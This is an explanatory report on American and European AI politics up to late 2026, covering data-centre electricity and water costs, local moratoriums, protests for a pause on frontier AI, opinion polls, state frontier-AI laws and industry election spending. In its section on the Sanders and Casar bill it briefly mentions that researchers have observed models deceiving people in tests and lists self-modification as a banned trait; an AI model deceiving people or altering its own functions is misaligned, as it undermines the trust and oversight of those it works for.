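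### Electricity bills

Evidence that data centres raise bills is strongest in PJM, the electricity market that serves all or part of 13 states, including Ohio and Virginia. PJM holds an annual auction to pay power plants to be available at peak demand, and utilities pass the cost on to customers. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that current and forecast demand from data centres accounted for $9.3 billion, or 63 per cent, of the $14.7 billion total for 2025–26.

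Growth in electricity demand does not always raise prices. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown most since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases. Much of what customers pay covers fixed costs such as wires, and a utility that sells more power can spread those costs over more sales, as long as the grid has spare capacity. Once new customers need new power plants and lines, the effect on households depends on who pays for them.

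Virginia has more data centres than any other state. Its legislature's auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their share of electricity costs at the time, but projected that continued growth could add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040.

Regulators can reduce the financial risk to households without stopping construction. Since 2025 the utility AEP Ohio has required new data centres above 25 megawatts to pay for at least 85 per cent of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years. If a developer overestimates its needs or leaves, other customers are less likely to pay for the lines built to serve it. Technology companies opposed the plan.

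A local ban does much less to hold down electricity bills. Prices in PJM depend on demand across the whole region, so residents of Piqua would save almost nothing if Meta built the same data centre in another county on the same grid. Only a limit that reduces total demand, or a rule about who pays, would address the problem.

### Water use

Nationally, data centres use little water. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that they directly consumed about 17 billion gallons in 2023, equal to roughly 0.1 per cent of what American public water systems supply. The power plants that served them consumed about twelve times as much, but usually elsewhere. Both figures have certainly grown since, though the direct share would still be small after several doublings.

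A data centre's effect on local water depends heavily on its cooling system and the local supply. Google's data centres in The Dalles, Oregon, used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, and the city went to court to keep the figure secret before releasing it. In Virginia, by contrast, auditors found that most data centres used no more water than a large office building. Residents therefore can't judge a project without its water figures, which developers often treat as confidential.

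Water shortages and noise from a data centre mainly affect the town that hosts it, while higher electricity prices affect a wider area. A town that refuses a data centre because of water use or noise therefore avoids the harm, although another town may suffer it instead.

### The case for hosting a data centre

Developers' best argument is tax revenue. Thor promised Urbana $3 million a year, or around $270 for each of its roughly 11,000 residents, and Diode made a similar promise to Peculiar and its school district. In the Virginia localities with established data-centre industries, data centres provided up to 31 per cent of local revenue without adding pupils to the schools that the money pays for.

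Tax breaks can greatly reduce the revenue a city receives from a data centre. *Project Klondike, explained* (2026), an anonymous website about the Piqua project, lists 100 per cent tax abatements lasting 15 and 30 years. If that is right, the city will receive little ordinary property tax from the site while they last, and Meta's $8 million pledge, worth 0.8 per cent of the project's cost, looks less generous. A council can bargain for more before it approves a project, but if it does so in secret, residents cannot judge the deal.

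President Trump has said that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" a big data centre, because of the jobs and taxes. The jobs are mostly temporary. According to Virginia's auditors, building a typical 250,000-square-foot data centre takes about 1,500 workers at its peak, but running it takes about 50. Building-trades unions have more to gain than most host towns, because their members can move from site to site for as long as the boom lasts, while each town keeps only the permanent jobs.

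Towns that have lost an employer may still welcome a data centre. The mill in Jay closed in 2023, leaving an industrial site with few other uses, and residents wanted the data centre that the state moratorium would have stopped. The main argument for leaving the choice to localities is that a statewide limit overrules towns that want a data centre, even though it protects those that do not.

Turner Lee and West argue in *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* that governments need to hold companies accountable, and that a moratorium alone will not do this. The criticism is fair when a council passes a moratorium and then does nothing. But a small town that receives an application from a trillion-dollar company may have no rules on water use or noise to enforce, and a year's moratorium gives it time to write some.

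### Earlier limits in Ireland and the Netherlands

Korolov (2026) reports in *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* that governments elsewhere also limit data centres. Ireland and the Netherlands began doing so before the current AI boom.

In Ireland the national grid operator, EirGrid, imposed the main limit. Data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 22 per cent in 2024, and most of the centres were around Dublin. In November 2021 the energy regulator told grid operators to consider local shortages before connecting any more. EirGrid then stopped offering new connections in the Dublin area, a pause it expected to last until about 2028. Environmental groups had called for limits, but fear of blackouts was the more immediate reason for this de facto moratorium. Some developers responded by arranging to generate their own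 power with gas from the gas network.

In December 2025 the regulator replaced the halt with conditions that let developers build again, but at a higher cost. New data centres must provide generation or storage to match their demand, and after a transition period must meet 80 per cent of their annual consumption with new Irish renewable power.

Dutch limits owe more to public opposition. In 2019, Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving data centres for a year, then allowed them again in designated areas with caps on power. The larger dispute began in Zeewolde, a farming municipality east of Amsterdam, where Meta wanted to build a 166-hectare data centre. The council approved it in December 2021. Three months later, a local party that opposed the project won the municipal election. Meta, which also needed land owned by the national government, suspended the plan and later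 dropped it.

The dispute also changed national policy. In February 2022 the Dutch government barred municipalities for nine months from approving new data centres larger than 10 hectares and 70 megawatts. It later made the restriction permanent, except at two locations in the north. The restriction kept Meta from moving its Zeewolde plan to a neighbouring municipality.

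## The campaign to pause frontier AI

People who want to halt frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time, have to persuade either the companies or a national government, because training a new model requires no permit that a town council could refuse, as it can for a data centre. By early December 2026 they had won no binding restriction, but support for a halt had spread from a few dozen activists to members of Congress and some of the AI companies' researchers.

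### From the 2023 letter to the 2025 statement

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, an American non-profit called the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

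No laboratory agreed to pause, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not yet training GPT-5, but the letter was probably not the reason, since he also complained that it lacked technical nuance.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI that spring to campaign for a pause under an international treaty. Two people took part in its first British protest, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). In August 2025 the British branch published a letter in which about 60 politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking a promise on safety testing. Google later gave the British government's AI Security Institute early access to its next major model, though it is unclear whether the letter had any influence.

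StopAI, which activists formed in the San Francisco area in 2024, uses civil disobedience to campaign for a permanent ban on AI that surpasses people. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices several times. The blockades led to arrests and a criminal case, but OpenAI did not change its plans.

In September 2025 a StopAI founder, Guido Reichstadter, went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices for 30 days to demand that the company stop racing its rivals. Two men began another strike outside Google DeepMind in London, and the longer of their fasts lasted just over two weeks. They wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say he would stop developing frontier models if every other laboratory did too. Neither company met the demands at the time. But Hassabis said in January 2026 that he would be open to such a pause, according to Stop The AI Race (2026), a group run by one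 of the London strikers, Michaël Trazzi. This was a small concession, because he would not have to stop anything until all his competitors agreed.

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a statement on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all intellectual tasks. Signers called for a ban on developing it until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported going ahead. Over 100,000 people signed, including Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. No government adopted the ban, but two American legislators proposed a stricter version eleven months later.

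### Warnings from laboratory staff

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, according to PBS News' *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two days later his post had over 150 million views. Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that he had not explained what anyone should do about it.

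Coxon's former colleagues who had stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI act as intended, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Four days after Coxon's post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that developers had to improve their models more slowly.

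Critics have often dismissed such warnings as marketing, since saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon had an unusually good answer, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he gained nothing from a higher valuation. Marketing also doesn't easily explain why, later that month, several staff endorsed a bill to stop their own work.

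Tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's British campaign in the following days. Foot attributes this both to the warnings and to news of AI agents hacking companies. The post was therefore a trigger event, though an unusual one, because Coxon mostly disclosed what researchers believed.

### Turnout at the 2026 protests

Most of the year's protests were small, both before and after Coxon's warning.

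| Date | Protest | Turnout |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | March past AI companies' offices in London | About 300 at its peak |
| 21 March | March to Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI in San Francisco | Dozens, or 189 on the organisers' page |
| 17 September | Rally at a technology conference in San Francisco | About two dozen |
| 20 October | "Freeze AI" walkout in 50 US cities and campuses | About two dozen at OpenAI, dozens of students in New York |
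| 21 November | PauseAI rally | About 1,000 |
| 5 December | March Against the Machines in London | Hundreds |

An activist's account of the February march in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) mentions "thousands" of marchers, but one of the organising groups counted 500 over the whole day, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. In San Francisco, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported dozens of protesters in March, and *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen in September, nine days after Coxon's post. The November figure, PauseAI's largest so far, comes from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

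The October walkout had the broadest backing. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions founded its organiser, Irreplaceable, which launched in August (KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026)). The group listed 22 partners, including National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the youth group Voters of Tomorrow and Stop the AI Race. Students at two New York colleges talked mainly about losing entry-level jobs and what AI was doing to people's ability to read and write (News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026)).

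Nobody has published a total for the walkout. If the 50 sites averaged 50 people, about 2,500 took part. By comparison, nearly a million people marched for the nuclear freeze in 1982, and an estimated 4 million joined the climate strike of September 2019 (The Nation's *Postcards From the Global Climate Strike*). More than 7 million Americans protested against the Trump administration on one day in October 2025, according to The Nation's *Views From the “No Kings” Protests* (2025).

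A fairer comparison may be with another student walkout twelve days earlier, against sexual violence, which involved more than 200 campuses and drew hundreds of people at UCLA alone (Daily Bruin's *Hundreds of UCLA students participate in national walkout against sexual violence* (2026)). It followed an alleged rape at Cornell University, so students were responding to a specific reported crime rather than a forecast.

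The AI campaign has been better at signing people up than at getting them to protest. The November rally drew about 1,000 people, the equivalent of 5 per cent of those who joined PauseAI in September, on a low estimate of 20,000 joiners. Small protests were enough to win restrictions on GM crops in Europe, but campaigners there had more allies in government.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their plan for a ban on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned, so his post cannot have prompted it. They unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September.

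The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment (Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026)). It would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

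The ban on precursors might have the larger effect at first. Researchers have already observed models deceiving people in tests, so the ban could cover models that companies sell today, depending on how regulators interpreted it. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and that he wanted medical breakthroughs from the technology.

The proposal would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans for the department's approval before developing such a system, and get its approval again before releasing it. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The pause has no fixed end date, so staff shortages at the department or lawsuits could prolong it for years.

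Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill. One, OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards, praised the sponsors but wanted a more measured approach.

The bill had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on much weaker rules. If it does not pass before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Calls to halt the AI race continued after the midterm elections, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026) reported in late November.

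But the new Congress faces the same obstacles. Opponents in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 of its 100 members vote to end debate. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, can veto bills until his term ends in January 2029. The bill is therefore very unlikely to become law before then. It could more realistically give Democrats who want to run for president in 2028 a position to adopt or reject.

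### Extinction, jobs and water

The people at these protests disagree about what is wrong with AI. PauseAI and Stop the AI Race mainly want to prevent human extinction. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes an astrophysics student and PauseAI volunteer who has suspended her degree because she thinks AI could wipe out humanity within two years. Pull the Plug, which helped organise both London marches, began with concerns about present harms such as job losses, misinformation and the use of artists' work without permission. It wants citizens' assemblies with legal power to decide how companies develop AI. Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of both Pull the Plug and the climate group Extinction Rebellion, told Transformer that campaigners do not have to choose between the two kinds of concern.

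In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that panic about an all-powerful AI helps AI companies by advertising their products and distracting people from harm that is already happening. They also object that "AI" covers so many technologies that it is often unclear what protesters oppose.

Campaigners who worry about extinction fear that a broad coalition will blur the demand for a pause. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, admired that group's narrow request for a conditional pause and would have skipped a march against AI in general. PauseAI's British branch concentrates on future risks and sees its name as a safeguard against dropping its call for a pause.

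These differences matter most when someone offers a compromise. A developer can satisfy people who worry about water by changing the cooling system, and a legislature can compensate workers who lose their jobs. Neither measure would reassure someone who expects the next model to be dangerous wherever the company trains it. Sanders's own proposals contain a similar tension. In June he proposed a public fund financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. A pause would probably lower the value of that stock, and so reduce the money the tax would raise.

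In *Crossing Movement Boundaries* (2003), the sociologist Nella Van Dyke studied protests by American college students between 1930 and 1990. She found that threats to many groups at once encouraged alliances between movements, while local threats encouraged alliances within a single movement. AI companies now worry nurses, illustrators and safety researchers, so her findings suggest that conditions are good for a broad alliance.

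Keeping the national coalition together may be harder. Farmers and environmentalists stay united against a data centre because blocking it gives both groups what they want. The demand to freeze AI can unite the national coalition in the same way, as long as nobody offers a compromise. A federal law with job protections and safety tests but no pause would probably split the coalition, because unions might accept it and PauseAI could not.

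### Attacks on property and the groups' rules on violence

A few opponents of AI have attacked property. Luccioni and LaCroix report that activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and that vandals damaged Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, and left the words "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". Mila was an odd target because its founder, Bengio, signed both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

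Threats to people have been rarer but more serious. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a warning about a StopAI co-founder. StopAI cut ties with him, saying he had assaulted another member and renounced non-violence. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man on suspicion of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home. He had posted in PauseAI's public online chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack.

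The main groups all reject violence. PauseAI and StopAI reject it in their rules, Pull The Plug describes itself as a non-violent movement, and Stop the AI Race told people who signed up for its March protest that it would be non-violent. By mid-afternoon, police had made no arrests at the London march on 5 December.

Researchers disagree about whether a radical minority helps or harms a cause. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports how 2,772 people responded to descriptions of fictional animal rights and climate groups. When one group used radical tactics such as destroying property, participants viewed a moderate group in the same movement more favourably because the radicals made it look reasonable by comparison.

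Evidence from real elections is less encouraging for radicals. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow compared American counties close to black-led protests in the 1960s with those farther away. Non-violent protests raised the Democratic vote among white people nearby, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans and probably helped Richard Nixon win in 1968.

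Both results can be true, because approving of a moderate group is different from voting for the party that would act on its demands. The experiment also depended on people telling the groups apart, which is a lot to expect of a public that has only just heard of PauseAI, StopAI and Stop the AI Race. An attack by someone loosely connected to one of them could easily damage all three.

### The case against a pause, and replies to it

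Trump's main argument is competition with China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September, adding that the United States was well ahead and would stay ahead. If American companies stopped and Chinese ones did not, the United States would lose its lead and the danger would remain. Casar said that people in the tech industry had raised this objection to a pause without a treaty. He replied that no other industry sets safety limits according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a good argument against self-regulation, but it doesn't address competition with China.

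Campaigners have two better replies. Stop the AI Race asks each company to pause only if all the others credibly do the same, so none would fall behind. The second reply is that if the American lead is as large as Trump says, the United States could lose some of it while negotiating and still be ahead. The objection applies more strongly to the Sanders and Casar bill than to the conditional pledge, because the bill would stop American companies first, though it would also instruct the government to seek international agreements.

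Opponents also point to the benefits that a pause would postpone, especially in medicine. About 62 million people die each year. If, hypothetically, advanced AI could prevent 5 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 3 million more deaths. But if a pause also cut the risk of human extinction by one percentage point, it would save, on average, about 83 million of the 8.3 billion people now alive. Under those assumptions, even a 25-year pause would save more lives than it lost, whereas a pause that did not reduce the risk would not be worthwhile even for a year. The disagreement is therefore more about whether the risk is real and whether a pause would lower it than about the value of AI's benefits.

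A pause might fail to lower the risk if companies or governments cheated. Campaigners reply that very few firms can make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could track where the chips go. Their argument is plausible for the largest training runs, but becomes less so as better methods let developers do the same work with fewer chips.

Another worry is that developers would make a sudden leap when a pause ended, because chips and methods would have kept improving in the meantime. This objection applies especially to the six-month pause that the 2023 letter proposed. The 2025 statement and the bill set no fixed end date, but someone would then have to decide when AI is safe enough, and researchers have no agreed test for that.

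### Responses from the British government and the UN

In September more than 70 British parliamentarians pressed the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support international safeguards on superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *Burnham Urged To Back Kill Switch for Superintelligent AI* (2026). On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out his plan to seek an agreement on human oversight and independent checks when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

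A week earlier, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had asked governments to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Neither man calls for a pause or credits the protesters in his main proposals.

The protesters' influence is hard to separate from that of the laboratory staff, whose warnings reached ministers, legislators and the public in the same week. PauseAI has a better claim to some influence in the British Parliament. It briefed MPs for a debate on AI safety in December 2025, and one of them, Iqbal Mohamed, later tabled PauseAI's proposed amendment to a cyber security bill.

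## Opinion polls, the 2026 US elections and the fight over state AI laws

Large majorities of Americans tell pollsters they support rules on AI, and California and New York have passed laws on frontier models. Many AI companies and investors want Congress to override these state laws (preemption), and some spent heavily on the 2026 elections to make that happen.

### Polls on AI and on rules for it

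In June 2025, half of Americans told the Pew Research Center that the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. Republicans and Democrats gave almost the same answers.

Americans are unusually worried by international standards. Pew asked the question in 25 countries that year, and in the median country 34 per cent were more concerned than excited. The United States and Italy had the highest shares and South Korea the lowest, at 16 per cent. Stanford University's 2025 *AI Index*, an annual data report, included a survey by the polling firm Ipsos in which 83 per cent of respondents in China agreed that AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and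 educated than the country as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller.

In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80 per cent of Americans, including 88 per cent of Democrats and 79 per cent of Republicans, wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Only 9 per cent preferred faster development with fewer rules. But few people can picture what they would lose if AI developed more slowly, and support might fall if the question mentioned losing a tool they use at work.

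Small changes in the wording of a poll question can greatly affect the results. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026) includes two similar questions that produced quite different results. One asked how optimistic or pessimistic people were "about the long-term impact of Artificial Intelligence on society as a whole". The other asked whether they were "optimistic or pessimistic about the future development of Artificial Intelligence".

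| Question | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Neither or not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term impact on society | 18% | 39% | 43% |
| Future development | 44% | 41% | 15% |

A journalist could use the first result to report that pessimists outnumber optimists two to one, or the second to report an even split. The share of pessimists was almost the same on both questions, but on the second, more people were optimistic and fewer gave no clear view. Many Americans therefore seem to have a mild or uncertain view of AI that depends on how pollsters ask about it.

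Interested groups can take advantage of this. In 2024 the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, ran three polls on a California AI safety bill and found support of 59 to 70 per cent. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, found 28 per cent in favour and 46 per cent against. In its question, the Chamber told respondents that small startups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines and that companies might leave the state.

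The parties differ more over data centres than over AI in general. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026), by University of Massachusetts researchers, describes a survey in which 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed a data centre in their community. Members of Congress are further apart. *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (Newsweek, 2026) scored every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). The party averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

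### How much AI mattered to voters

Polls from 2026 seem to conflict on whether AI affected people's votes. In June, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name "the most important political issue right now" in their own words. AI was not among the twelve categories of answer it listed, which ranged from the economy (34 per cent) to climate (1 per cent). In Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026), economic issues also came first among the topics voters most wanted to hear candidates discuss.

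In an NBC News poll in October, only 3 per cent of voters called AI data centres the most important issue facing the country, but in NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) says commentators used the October figure to play down the issue, and argues that the exit poll proved them wrong. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, then reported a survey by the Republican polling firm Cygnal in which just 1 per cent said AI had driven their vote.

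| Poll | What people had to do | Result for AI or data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research, January | Say how important issues were | 29th of 39 issues |
| Napolitan News Service, June | Name one issue in their own words | Not among the answers listed |
| NBC News, October | Choose the most important issue | 3% |
| NBC exit poll, November | Say how much data centres affected their vote | 56% crucial or major |
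| Cygnal, November | Say what drove their vote | 1% |

These results can all be right, because the polls asked different kinds of question. Voters who could name only one issue had to leave out others, such as grocery prices, to choose AI, while voters who rated issues one at a time could call all of them major. If the 3 per cent who put data centres first were all among the 56 per cent who called them a major factor, about 19 in 20 of that larger group cared more about something else. Some people will also call an issue important because a pollster has just mentioned it.

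The categories also overlap. Reason points out that voters' main concern about data centres is electricity prices, and that the cost of living came first in the same NBC poll. Someone angry about an electricity bill could reasonably give either answer.

Timing explains some of the difference between the January ranking and the exit poll. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reported later Blue Rose polling that found AI had become a bigger election issue than guns, climate change or abortion. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. American networks usually share one exit poll, so this may be the same finding as NBC's rather than confirmation of it.

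When half of voters consider an issue major, candidates have a reason to avoid the unpopular side, even if very few voters put it first. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) reported more than $45 million in spending on campaign advertisements that mentioned data centres between January and early September. By August, candidates in both parties were distancing themselves from projects their leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). They may still put little effort into AI once elected, when prices and healthcare compete for their time.

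### State laws on frontier AI

California's legislature passed the first major state bill on frontier AI, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

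OpenAI, Google, Meta and several prominent Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. He objected that because the bill regulated models by size and cost, it could miss small models used for risky decisions while covering large ones used for harmless work. Supporters replied that only the largest models were likely to have the dangerous abilities the bill was meant to address.

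A year later Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and to protect employees who raise concerns. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law leaves out SB 1047's audits and shutdown requirement. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

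New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, which is stricter than California's general deadline. The law takes effect in January 2027.

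Neither law limits how powerful a model may be or requires a developer to pause. Both states moved from controlling what companies could release to requiring them to disclose their activities. Both governors, who were Democrats, insisted on the change, even though voters in their states leaned the other way in most polls. Few voters would have punished them for it, while the companies were paying close attention.

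### Attempts at federal preemption

AI companies want one national framework and argue that 50 different state regimes would slow development and help China (Stan, 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). They can also object to state laws on democratic grounds, because most leading American developers are based in California and its legislature can in effect write rules for the whole country, although people elsewhere cannot vote for it. Opponents reply that preempting state laws without strong federal rules would leave no rules at all. The cost of complying with different state laws is also small so far, because California's and New York's are so similar.

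In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version, which Ted Cruz of Texas championed, would instead have withheld some federal broadband money from states that regulated AI. Forty state attorneys general had already objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the idea. Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety, but Blackburn withdrew her support within about a day.

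On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Once the compromise had failed, its supporters had nothing to gain from a losing vote, and even Cruz voted to remove the provision. Public opinion was only one reason for the defeat. State officials of both parties wanted to keep their powers, and they could reach senators more easily than most campaigners.

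Supporters of preemption tried to add it to the annual defence bill that autumn and failed again. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. He also asked advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and some other areas.

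An executive order cannot cancel a state law. The federal government has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, which can take years. The threat of losing broadband money may still discourage a state legislature that needs it. The threat did not stop the laws on children's use of chatbots, which fell within one of the exceptions.

### Preemption after the elections

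Democrats had won 54 Senate seats and 259 House seats by 6 November 2026, according to *Did Data Centers Make the Difference for Democrats?* (Aronoff, 2026). From January 2027, supporters of preempting state AI laws will need Democratic votes even for a simple majority. Until then, Republicans could try once more to attach preemption to a must-pass bill, but they would normally need some Democratic senators' votes to end debate.

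Preemption is now most likely to pass through a bargain in which Democrats accept a national standard in return for stronger federal rules. Some advocates of regulation want broad federal legislation. Mills reports that Nick Penniman, founder of the political reform group Issue One, told a *Newsweek* webinar that the country needed product-liability rules and an agency able to evaluate AI systems before release. But Trump could veto any law with rules he considered too strict, and Democrats have little reason to give up state laws in exchange for weak federal rules.

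If the two sides cannot agree, state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act stay in force. The need for broad agreement in Washington makes the Sanders and Casar bill very unlikely to pass, but it also protects these state laws.

States may well pass more laws. Aronoff reports that 75 per cent of Americans will live in a state with a Democratic governor if the party's leads hold. But Newsom and Hochul, both Democrats, each rejected or weakened a bill their own party had passed. Governors may worry more than legislators do about losing investment, so more Democratic governors won't necessarily mean stricter laws.

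### Leading the Future and Public First

Much of the industry's election money went through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Two networks dominated election spending on AI, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The details below come from *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) and *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

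| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, through an associated non-profit; its chief executive Dario Amodei, $1 million |
| Largest known spending | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Alex Bores |

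Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing and had just over $20 million left after the election. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to the non-profit associated with Public First on condition that the money not go towards elections, though it could still pay for policy work. Together, AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a network that the cryptocurrency industry had used in the 2024 elections. Fairshake spent large sums attacking a few critics and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. If the strategy works, the industry does not have to defeat many critics, because other legislators see what happened and keep quiet.

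### The Bores primary

The main test came in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where one candidate was Alex Bores, a state assembly member who had co-written the RAISE Act. According to Sledge, the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against him, 42 per cent of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries that year. Stan's figures for each network add up to about $23 million, probably because the two counts cover different dates or kinds of spending.

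Bores came second to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have kept a prominent sponsor of regulation out of Congress, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the group gained little in policy. Public First had spent nearly twice as much on the losing side. Without a poll from before the advertisements began, it is hard to tell whether either network changed the result, and their campaigns may have largely offset each other.

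The effect on other legislators is also unclear. A legislator considering sponsoring an AI bill now knows that opponents may spend $8 million on attacks and that supporters may spend even more in reply. Fairshake's targets in 2024 had no comparable protection, which is a reason to expect legislators to fear the AI industry less than they fear the crypto industry, as long as Public First's donors keep giving.

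The industry became more cautious after June. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and suggested that the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### Results in November and misleading win rates

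Leading the Future's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two affiliated super PACs spent $4.8 million to support the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" in advertisements and won. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune count cited by Stan. If voters had mainly judged candidates on AI, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. The shared losses look more like the result of a bad year for Republicans.

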